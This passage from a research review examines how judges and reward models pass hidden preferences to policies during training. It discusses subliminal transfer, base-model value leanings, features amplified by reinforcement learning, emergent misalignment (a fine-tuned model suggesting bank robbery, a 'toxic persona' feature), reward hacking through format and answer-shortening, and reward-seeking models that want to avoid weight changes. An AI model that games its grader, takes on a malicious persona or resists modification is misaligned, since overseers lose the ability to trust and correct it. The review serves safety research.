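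Training on these pairs raised the policy's preference for the judge's animal, and training on them with the labels reversed lowered it. For cats, DPO produced about five-sixths of the increase that Magistrali and colleagues measured in a student trained with Cloud's original method, while fine-tuning on the chosen sequences alone produced about a seventh. The effect was weakest for pandas. A second round of writing, judging and training strengthened the effect in some cases.

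The judge had more influence than the one bit per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues describe, because it also picked the pair. There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst sequence from five, which amounts to about 4.3 bits. Subtracting the neutral score also removed nearly everything that the biased and neutral judges had in common, so the labels mostly reflected the trait. An ordinary judge's scores would mix a trait like this with much larger influences. The experiments don't show whether the shared model mattered, since Magistrali and colleagues left tests across architectures to future work.

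### A judge that scores nonsense

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the closest test of what scores alone can pass on. The policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, were small instruction-tuned models that wrote lists of either invented words or numbers with two decimal places. The judge was the policy's own starting model, given a favourite animal either by an instruction ("You love elephants...") or by fine-tuning on 400 preference examples. The reward was the log-likelihood the judge assigned to each list. Kim and Choi trained each policy for 80 steps using group relative policy optimization, with eight lists per prompt and a KL penalty. Lists that named either of the study's two animals received the lowest reward in their group.

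A policy's feelings about animals, so to speak, can drift during such training for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. It learns the required format, for instance, and settles on more typical lists. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs. Both members of a pair had the same starting weights and prompts, but their judges favoured different animals, $T$ and $E$. The *preference margin* $B$ is the log-probability that a policy gives to the name of $T$ minus that of $E$, averaged over 40 sentences about favourite animals. If $\Delta B_T$ and $\Delta B_E$ are the changes in $B$ under the two judges, the transfer is

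$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta B_T - \Delta B_E).$$

In one experiment, $B$ rose by 0.216 under a judge that favoured shrews and by 0.159 under a judge that favoured cuttlefish. Both policies moved toward shrews, so only the difference between the two increases reflects which animal each judge favoured. That difference gives a transfer of about 0.029.

Kim and Choi ran 48 experiments, which they call cells, one for each combination of two policies, two ways of building the judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. They excluded two cells because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, which means that at most 5% of the results that pass are expected to be false positives. One more cell just missed that rate but met their looser criterion. In all 18 cells the policy moved in the judge's direction, and six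 of the 18 used only numbers.

The effects were small. $S$ averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells. An $S$ of 0.035 means that the two policies' margins differ by 0.07, so the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the policies by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07.

To check that the judges' disagreement caused the transfer, Kim and Choi split each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which they differed. In two cells, they trained both policies on the average alone. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, and neither result differed significantly from zero. The policies still moved about as far from their starting points and wrote equally valid lists. This is strong evidence that the policies picked up the preference from the scores, even though it accounted for only a few percent of the scores' variance.

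### What happens in the first step

A short calculation shows what the scores need to contain. For an answer $y$, let $A_T(y)$ and $A_E(y)$ be the advantages under the two judges, standardized within the group of eight. Reinforcing $y$ changes the margin in proportion to

$$k(y) = \nabla_\theta B \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

This is positive when making the list $y$ more likely also makes the name of $T$ more likely relative to $E$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the first step changes the margin under judge $T$ by about $\eta \sum_i A_T(y_i)\,k(y_i)$, and likewise for $E$. Half the difference is

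$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d(y_i)\,k(y_i) = \eta N\, \mathrm{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k, \qquad d(y) = \frac{A_T(y)-A_E(y)}{2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers in the step (256), $d(y)$ measures how much more judge $T$ favours an answer than judge $E$ does, and $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of $d$ and $k$ over the answers. The correlation, $\mathrm{corr}(d,k)$, determines whether the policy moves toward or away from the judge's preference. If the sloth judge favours the lists whose reinforcement makes "sloth" more likely, its preference passes to the policy. If the correlation is zero, no preference passes in this step, however strongly the judges disagree. If it is negative, the policy moves away from the judge's preference.

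The formula also agrees with the single-number argument, since two judges that score every training answer identically have $d = 0$ throughout.

Cloud's theorem partly carries over to this setting. Suppose two fine-tuned judges have weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$ and $\theta_0 - \Delta$. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ at $\theta_0$, minus its average over the group. Half the difference between the judges' scores is then about $\Delta \cdot g(y)$. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the policies' first updates differ in the direction $\sum_y g(y)\,(g(y)\cdot\Delta)$, and

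$$\Delta \cdot \sum_y g(y)\,\big(g(y)\cdot\Delta\big) = \sum_y \big(\Delta \cdot g(y)\big)^2 \ge 0.$$

So even a single number per answer can move a policy toward the judge's weights, if the number is a log-likelihood and both models started from $\theta_0$. In practice this guarantees very little, since Kim and Choi measured a cosine of only about 0.002 between this update and the difference in the judges' weights. The result also does not determine the sign of the change in $B$, which depends on a different direction.

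Judges that differ only in their instructions have identical weights, so this version of the argument doesn't apply to them. For teachers that differ only in their instructions, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in the model's hidden states, and that training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student weakly in that direction.

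### From a judge's preference to a policy's answers

Kim and Choi divide the transfer into four stages:

- *Emission* is the appearance of the judge's animal in its scores, beyond the variation among judges that favour the same animal.
- *Absorption* is the correlation between $d$ and $k$ before training starts.
- *Transfer* is the accumulated effect $S$ after 80 steps, during which the paired policies write increasingly different lists.
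- *Behaviour* is a change in the answers that the policy would actually give.

Emission occurred in 45 of the 46 cells. In the invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. In the numbers, each animal in the instruction came with a bias toward larger or smaller values, unrelated to the animal's real size.

Most of the signal apparently came from the mere presence of the animal's name in the judge's instruction. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in that instruction, most of the judges' biases remained, and transfer still occurred in three of the six cells they retrained. In one of these cells, the policy whose judge was told it hated otters moved toward otters relative to its partner, whose judge was told it hated beavers. The transfer $S$ was 0.053, compared with 0.038 when the judges were told they loved these animals.

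Absorption predicted transfer moderately well. Its correlation with $S$ was 0.49 in the 35 cells where Kim and Choi could average over eight versions of each judge. The sign of absorption often depended on which of the two names was more sensitive to a general push toward animal names, usually the one to which the policy initially gave a lower probability. Designers don't choose which name is more sensitive and would have no reason to check.

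Absorption also changed as the policies learned. Late in training, it had the same sign as the final transfer in only 51 of 102 recorded pairs of policies, no better than chance. A developer could therefore use it to predict the initial direction of transfer, but not the result of a particular training run.

The judge's choice of animal rarely affected the policy's own answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells, and the policy's choice moved toward the judge's in two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests. One reason is that the shift often didn't extend to the capitalized singular name that begins a direct answer, such as "Sloth".

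### Judges that prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers

Kim and Choi then repeated the procedure with traits that developers would want to keep out of a policy. One judge's instruction expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, and its partner's a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the twelve cells had 40 pairs of policies. The table gives the average transfer divided by its standard deviation across pairs, with results that met the statistical criterion in bold:

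| Judge's preference | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude over polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.20 | **−0.57** |
| Harsh over gentle | 0.07 | 0.10 | **0.95** | **0.62** |
| Persuasive over neutral | 0.10 | **0.51** | **0.42** | **−0.41** |

Four cells ended with transfer toward the judge's preference and two with transfer away from it. In the persuasive–neutral cell with Qwen and numbers, the policy moved toward the judge early in training but had reversed by step 64. In the rude–polite cell with numbers, the rude judge made the policy describe itself as more polite by the main measure, but the policy leaned toward rudeness in tests with questions about its manner.

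Absorption was measured before training, and the three cells where it was weakest or most negative showed no transfer at any point. Transfer in the other nine began in the direction absorption predicted. Kim and Choi propose checking judges this way for a list of unwanted traits. By step 80, however, absorption had almost no relation to the size of the transfer.

The policy's answers became ruder and harsher in some cells, which is a safety concern, but the shifts were small. Where the choice implied by the policy's probabilities moved in the judge's direction, it moved by at most one percentage point.

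### What follows for a concept such as accuracy

These experiments count against a strong version of the sceptical case, in which a judge's origin makes no difference because the policy receives only its scores. Those scores contain small variations that the designers did not intend, and the policy's weights determine how it responds to them. A judge that detects accuracy and one that detects style will seldom give exactly the same score to every answer. Even when both score all the accurate answers higher in training, the remaining differences could push the policy toward one concept or the other.

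Kim and Choi's results give little reason to expect that these differences favour accuracy whenever the judge does, which would have supported the shared-backbone argument. In their experiments, having a preference wasn't enough for a judge to pass it on, even to a copy of the model it came from. They fine-tuned some judges on comparisons that named both animals, instead of examples about one animal. These judges had the same stated preference and starting model as before, and they applied the preference correctly to new comparisons, but they didn't reproduce the original transfer in the three cells tested.

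The reward also differed from what most judges provide. A log-likelihood measures the probability the judge assigns to an exact string of tokens, so it reflects the judge's habits involving letters and numbers. It resembles the implicit rewards in Razin and colleagues' experiments more than the output of a scoring head. A judge that rates answers for quality might give all eight nonsense lists the same score, which would leave nothing to transmit. But developers use likelihoods as rewards in some forms of training, and transfer may not require fine gradations in the scores. When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order, transfer in two cells stayed about the same.

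Using nonsense text also removed the most important signal for accuracy. When a policy writes real answers, a judge can reward the accurate ones based on what they say, and this ordinary effect could be much larger than any hidden one. None of these experiments tests whether a policy is more likely to learn accuracy from such rewards when it and the judge began as the same model.

A KL penalty would not reliably block hidden transfer either. Kim and Choi established transfer in one of the cells that combined Qwen, numbers and an instructed judge, even though the policy in those cells ended at a KL divergence of only about 0.09 from its starting point.

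### Judges and teachers from other models

To find out whether the common starting model mattered, Kim and Choi replaced the judges and kept everything else the same. They first exchanged the two small models, so that Qwen judged Llama and the reverse. Then they took eight cells with established transfer and trained them with 8-billion-parameter judges from both families. The last column gives the result for the policy's own model as judge in the same cells:

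| Judge | Cells | Established | Average $S$ | Average $S$ with own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other family, similar size | 46 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Own family, 8B | 8 | 0 | −0.007 | 0.041 |
| Other family, 8B | 8 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.041 |

The new judges' preferences showed up in their scores about as strongly as before, but on different lists. The correlation between $d$ for a new judge and $d$ for the policy's own model averaged 0.12 or less. A larger judge from the same family matched the policy's own model hardly better than a judge from another company did.

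The absence of established cells is limited evidence because Kim and Choi used only eight pairs of policies per cell for these comparisons, while every cell with established transfer in the main experiments had at least 16. The 0.041 for the eight cells is probably somewhat high, because Kim and Choi picked cells in which transfer had already succeeded. The comparison across all 46 cells avoids this selection. When more precise cells had more weight, the policy's own model produced 0.010 more transfer than the other family's model, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.014. With equal weights, the difference was similar, but its interval just included zero.

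This means that a reward model copied from the policy's own checkpoint differs in practice from one that is only in the same model family. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model from the same family that was far smaller than its policy. If the results hold at that scale, such a policy would pick up little from its reward model this way, whether useful or harmful.

Work on imitation points to a less absolute conclusion. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that the student and teacher must share their initial weights, because the student has to trace small shifts in the data back to the same biases that produced them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with families of small models whose pretraining differed in controlled ways. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal, had it write numbers and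 trained students on them. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points:

| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, frequency | Pythia, gain | OLMo, frequency | OLMo, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
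| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Pretraining data" here means the order of the data for the Pythia models and the choice of corpus for the OLMo models. Transfer occurred in every condition, and also between models of different sizes and between the two families, but it was far stronger when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required long training that made the student worse at predicting text in general.

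Part of the dispute comes from two uses of the word "initialization". In Cloud's theorem it means the weights from which fine-tuning starts, which for a language model are the finished pretrained weights. Tang and colleagues use it for the random weights before pretraining. Two of their models can share those random weights and still have quite different weights when fine-tuning begins, so only the first row of the table satisfies the theorem's condition. The theorem predicts transfer when that condition is met but doesn't rule it out otherwise. The results therefore contradict the claim that a shared start is necessary, but not the theorem.

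They conflict less with Kim and Choi's results than they first appear to. Both studies find that transfer is much stronger within one model, and Kim and Choi's average for the other family's judges doesn't rule out a small effect. Imitation also gives a student far more information than a score does. Both studies also suggest that preferences can pass between models through cues that the models treat alike. When Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, discarding their order and any relation to the prompt, 40–92% of same-model transfer remained in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. In Kim and Choi's experiments, judges from every model favoured the letters of their animal's name. When Llama judged Qwen's invented words, absorption and transfer had a correlation of 0.84 across ten cells. Absorption didn't predict transfer well for numbers, which offered no such common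 cue.

A second experiment by Tang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a special role for the shared model. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token at each position. The student picked up the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own model did. But the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced transfer within one model and almost eliminated it from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. So much of what the student picked up was an explicit preference for animal words, which a judge's single score doesn't show directly.

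Studies also disagree about which training methods produce the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that updating all the weights did not produce it in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that it appeared only with an adaptive optimizer and low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues produced it in the 160-million-parameter Pythia by updating all the weights with plain gradient descent. Both findings may be right for the models and settings tested, so it is hard to guess how strong the effect would be in a large production run.

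Tang and colleagues also compared checkpoints from a single pretraining run, and found that a model's ability to pass on a preference develops separately from its ability to acquire one. When the training text was numbers, the product of one factor for the teacher's checkpoint and another for the student's, corrected for how close together the checkpoints were, explained 95–98% of the variation in transfer among Pythia checkpoints. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, teachers from step 2,000 of pretraining passed their preference to students from much later, but later teachers passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000.

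## Which pretrained features preference and reward training select

A pretrained backbone encodes many more features than any one task needs, so later training relies on only some of them. In the earlier calculation with accuracy and style, each feature's share of the score grew with the square of its strength in the backbone. Pretraining produces that strength, and a feature can be present for a long time before it is strong enough to outweigh the others.

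### Representing a feature before preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured separately whether a model can represent a feature and whether it tends to rely on it. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

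They first fine-tuned each model to classify sentences by a single feature. Some features were linguistic, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and others were superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Most models did this almost perfectly. The exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which did poorly on two of the four linguistic features.

They then fine-tuned the models on sentences in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature always occurred together, and tested them on sentences in which the two conflicted. Across 20 such pairings, models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface feature, even though they could represent the linguistic one. Only the public version regularly favored the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

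A few fine-tuning examples that separated the two features changed this, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples separated the two, while those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. For one pairing of features, 10 such examples out of 10,000 were enough for the public version.

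This is encouraging for the shared-backbone argument, because DeepSeek-V4 was trained on roughly a thousand times as much text as the public RoBERTa. But RoBERTa learned to prefer grammar over features like capital letters, probably because grammar is more useful for predicting text. Confident style also helps predict text, so further pretraining might strengthen it as much as accuracy. The results also varied by feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capitalization, so a general tendency toward deeper features wouldn't be enough to predict which feature a model will use in a particular case.

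Sometimes the gap between having a feature and using it lies almost entirely in a network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures. In most of the training pictures, waterbirds appeared over water and landbirds over land. The table gives accuracy for the combination of bird and background on which each classifier did worst, and its worst accuracy when the same birds appeared on plain grey:

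| Training pictures with matching background | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the classifier that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background recognized birds well when the background was removed. Its features for birds were nearly as good as those of a classifier trained on balanced data, but its predictions relied more on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that they could correct such classifiers by retraining only the last layer on a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the bird. This matched or beat the best methods of the time.

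These classifiers were pretrained on ordinary photographs, so they may have started with good features for birds. A second experiment trained networks from scratch. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a harder picture, and in training the two always indicated the same answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit and misclassified every image in the worst group of mismatched pairs. A new linear classifier could still identify the harder picture from the networks' features when it was a piece of clothing, but the features were much less useful when it was a car or truck.

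Developers can fix this with little compute by retraining the last layer, if they have examples that separate the two features. This may work less well for a policy than for a reward model, because a policy's last layer has to connect accuracy to every word the policy might write.

### What reward models keep from their base models

When preference data contain little information about a question, a reward model may keep the answer its base model already favoured. Christian and colleagues studied this with *exhaustive token search*, a method that takes a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and uses the reward model to score and rank every token in its vocabulary as an answer. An earlier search of this kind compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest,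 while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used a psychologists' dictionary of words for *agency*, which concerns individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Each model scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst.

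When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect an evaluation and not just a bias toward certain words. The differences between the two groups were medium-sized, and even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

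The results were less clear for a second dictionary, which covers moral concerns. Words for care showed the same reversal. But the Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst, so those differences are hard to interpret as values.

The base models showed the same split between agency and communion before anyone built a reward model from them. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns, and found it in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They also treated the difference between two models as an implicit reward and asked which words it would favour if it turned Gemma into Llama. The raw log-ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the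 two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

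The ten reward models differed in their training as well as their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of training. Longer training on the same comparisons therefore didn't remove the gap. More comparisons helped, and it took about 100,000 to mitigate the gap.

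That number applies only to one pair of models and one dimension of value. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap from the Llama model remained at the largest amount of data tested and, if anything, widened during training. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those models kept their language-modeling heads and were trained with a term to preserve text generation, which might have preserved the leaning too. Christian and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, so training every weight might remove more of the leaning.

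A reward model and a policy from the same base may therefore agree because both lean toward the base's values, which need not be the values the designers intended. The formula for the optimal policy shows how the two leanings combine. Suppose people have no preference between two answers, but the starting model writes the first twice as often as the second. A reward model from the same base scores the first answer 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 10$, the odds of the first answer over the second become

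$$2 \times e^{10 \times 0.1} \approx 5.4.$$

The KL penalty preserves the original leaning, and the reward model adds to it. If the developers then checked the policy against the reward model, the two would agree. This problem is probably smaller for accuracy than for broad values, because preference data contain many comparisons between accurate and inaccurate answers and few that involve love and freedom.

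### Value trade-offs in trained policies

The calculation above describes an ideal policy, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies on their reward models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed real policies through preference training in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. In one scenario from their test, somebody has baked a cake and asks a knowledgeable friend for an opinion. The model is given the friend's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks the friend's reply from eight options. A person who wants to be both honest and kind might call a one-star cake "not amazing".

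To infer a model's priorities from its choices, they used an existing model of polite speech in people. It assumes that a speaker with true opinion $s$ chooses the reply $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}]\big).$$

The three utilities measure how well the reply conveys the truth, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter $\phi$ describes this balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The weights $\omega$ are the speaker's priorities, and $\alpha$ controls how closely the speaker's choices follow them.

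Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets, once with DPO and once with reinforcement learning against a reward model, for eight runs in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did under both datasets and both methods, and the two never converged. Both models gave more weight to information when trained on the dataset that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions than on the one that emphasizes harmlessness.

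$\phi$ was the exception. With DPO, it rose almost to 1 for Qwen, while Llama kept a more even balance. With reinforcement learning, all four runs ended near 0.7. They all used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 and one of the ten that Christian and colleagues examined. ArmoRM may have moved policies from both families toward the same balance, which would mean that a reward model can override a policy's own tendency even when the two have different base models. However, no run used a different reward model for comparison.

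If a base model's priorities persist through later training, that doesn't show they came from pretraining. Developers had already instruction-tuned both starting models, and Murthy and colleagues gave each only one further round of supervised training and one of preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through both stages and found that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values, while later preference training rarely realigns them. It also found that different preference algorithms led to different values even with the same data. If a policy starts as a copy of a supervised fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning examples may matter as much as the pretrained concepts.

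### What reinforcement learning amplifies

These studies infer a model's priorities from its outputs. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined its features directly in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize. The researchers trained a single autoencoder on hidden states from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each of its 12,288 features had the same meaning throughout. Separate autoencoders for each stage would have numbered their features differently.

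The main policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which learned to solve mathematics problems over 600 training steps. An automatic check gave a reward only if the answer was correct and appeared inside a required marker. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the boundaries between steps or paragraphs. Features for the people, objects and units in the problems became weaker.

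To see whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added them to the starting model's hidden states without any training:

| Model | Correct and in marker | Correct in any format | Uses marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

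The intervention reproduced nearly all the effects of training, and most of the gain in both cases came from putting answers in the right format. The reward itself helps to explain this. If $c$ is the share of answers that are correct and $w$ the share that use the marker, the average reward is roughly $R = cw$, and so

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w} = c \approx 0.28, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial c} = w \approx 0.09.$$

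At the start, a one-percentage-point increase in answers using the marker raised the reward about three times as much as the same increase in correct answers. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, 98% of answers used the marker, and improving correctness had become more valuable than increasing marker use. By then 40.8% of answers were correct, up from 30.0% for the starting model in that comparison. Training can thus select a superficial feature first and a deeper one later, as long as the deeper one can still raise the reward.

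Even the gains in correctness seem to have come largely from abilities the model already had. Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the version from before reinforcement learning, it solved all 29 at least once.

But activating an existing feature doesn't necessarily enable a policy to use it well. Removing a group of arithmetic features from the trained model reduced its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features had little effect. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting model improved accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with 34 from reinforcement learning. The arithmetic features stayed active while the trained model wrote a solution, but faded in the starting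 model. This is evidence against the idea that training only has to point the policy to a concept, at least when using the concept takes many steps.

The experiments don't test whether a policy inherits features from a judge, because the reward came from an automatic check, which has no learned features. They also used small models, and Du and colleagues established the causal results only for the smallest.

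Another run shows that a learned habit can be narrow. The policy learned to give only the bare answer to its training prompts, so its responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for other mathematics problems.

### Narrow training that engages a broad concept

Training a model on a narrow task can also have unintended effects on its behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice about cars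 suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

Wang and colleagues then produced emergent misalignment with rewards alone, without giving the policy any examples of bad answers. The policy was OpenAI's o3-mini, and a language model scored its answers, with instructions to reward inaccurate ones in a single field. In many of the fields tested, this made the policy broadly misaligned. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, so the policy's earlier training also mattered.

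To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's hidden states and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features represented sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model takes on their other traits too.

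The type of bad advice affected which features became active. Training on obviously wrong answers strengthened features for satire and fictional sarcasm, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong answers strengthened a feature for understatement. The evidence is less direct for the policies trained with rewards, because the autoencoder experiments used GPT-4o, but some of these policies mentioned a "bad boy" or similar persona in their written reasoning.

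Training on bad advice also weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model without making the answers incoherent. Suppressing many of the protective features in the original model did little to make it misaligned, so the change of character seems to need both a new persona and a weaker old one.

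*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also supports the idea that pretraining influences how far misalignment spreads. It used small models and artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. The models were pretrained with different amounts of the misaligned version, then trained on the aligned version, and finally trained narrowly on the misaligned one. For a hard task, more exposure to the misaligned version in pretraining raised the effect in other domains from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect in the trained domain. For an easy task, it made almost no difference. A model may therefore need to encounter a complicated concept in pretraining for narrow training to bring it out across domains, but be able to learn a simple concept later.

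Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's hidden states on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment. They found no strong example, so the broad concept of misalignment was hard to avoid, at least in that setting.

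### Why both sides can claim emergent misalignment

Defenders of the shared-backbone argument take these results to show that a single number per answer can connect a policy's behaviour to a broad concept from pretraining, even on questions far from the training data. If this works for malice, it might also work for honesty. Wang and colleagues also found that the misalignment is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The health advice worked despite coming from an unrelated field, as one would expect if the examples restored a general persona.

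Sceptics can reply that the policy learned the wrong broad concept. The judge rewarded inaccuracy in one field, and its instructions did not mention malice. Bad advice about cars could come from a careless writer, a joker or a villain, and the reward was the same for all three. Which of them the policy came to resemble depended on its associations from pretraining. This is close to the situation in the single-number argument, where the judge applies one concept correctly and the policy acts on another.

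The sceptics' reply is stronger as an account of how training selects a concept, because it explains why the policy went beyond what the judge rewarded. It gives less reason for pessimism about accuracy. Pretraining may associate accurate advice mostly with good concepts, such as care and honesty, and a policy that also acquired those would be better than its reward required. But it may also associate accurate advice with an authoritative tone, which would bring back the original problem.

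The realignment results don't show which is more likely. The realigned model had been a helpful assistant until shortly before, so the good examples may have revived a persona that extensive earlier training had built. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with a judge that rewarded accurate answers, but those policies already behaved well at the start, so a test for malicious answers would not have detected whether the reward connected their behaviour more firmly to accuracy.

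## Whether longer training makes the policy track the grader instead

The policy in the invented example could pursue accuracy or a proxy such as confident style. It could also pursue whatever its grader rewards, by working out which answer will score best and giving that answer. If the grader rewards accuracy, such a policy needs the concept of accuracy, but only to predict the score.

*Reward-seeking* means choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, count a policy as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. The style-seeking policy earns full reward in training but doesn't qualify, because it would keep writing confidently even if it learned that the grader had begun to penalize confidence. The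 definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker more narrowly, as a model that wants high reward on the current episode, and warns that nearby motivations may be at least as plausible and carry different risks.

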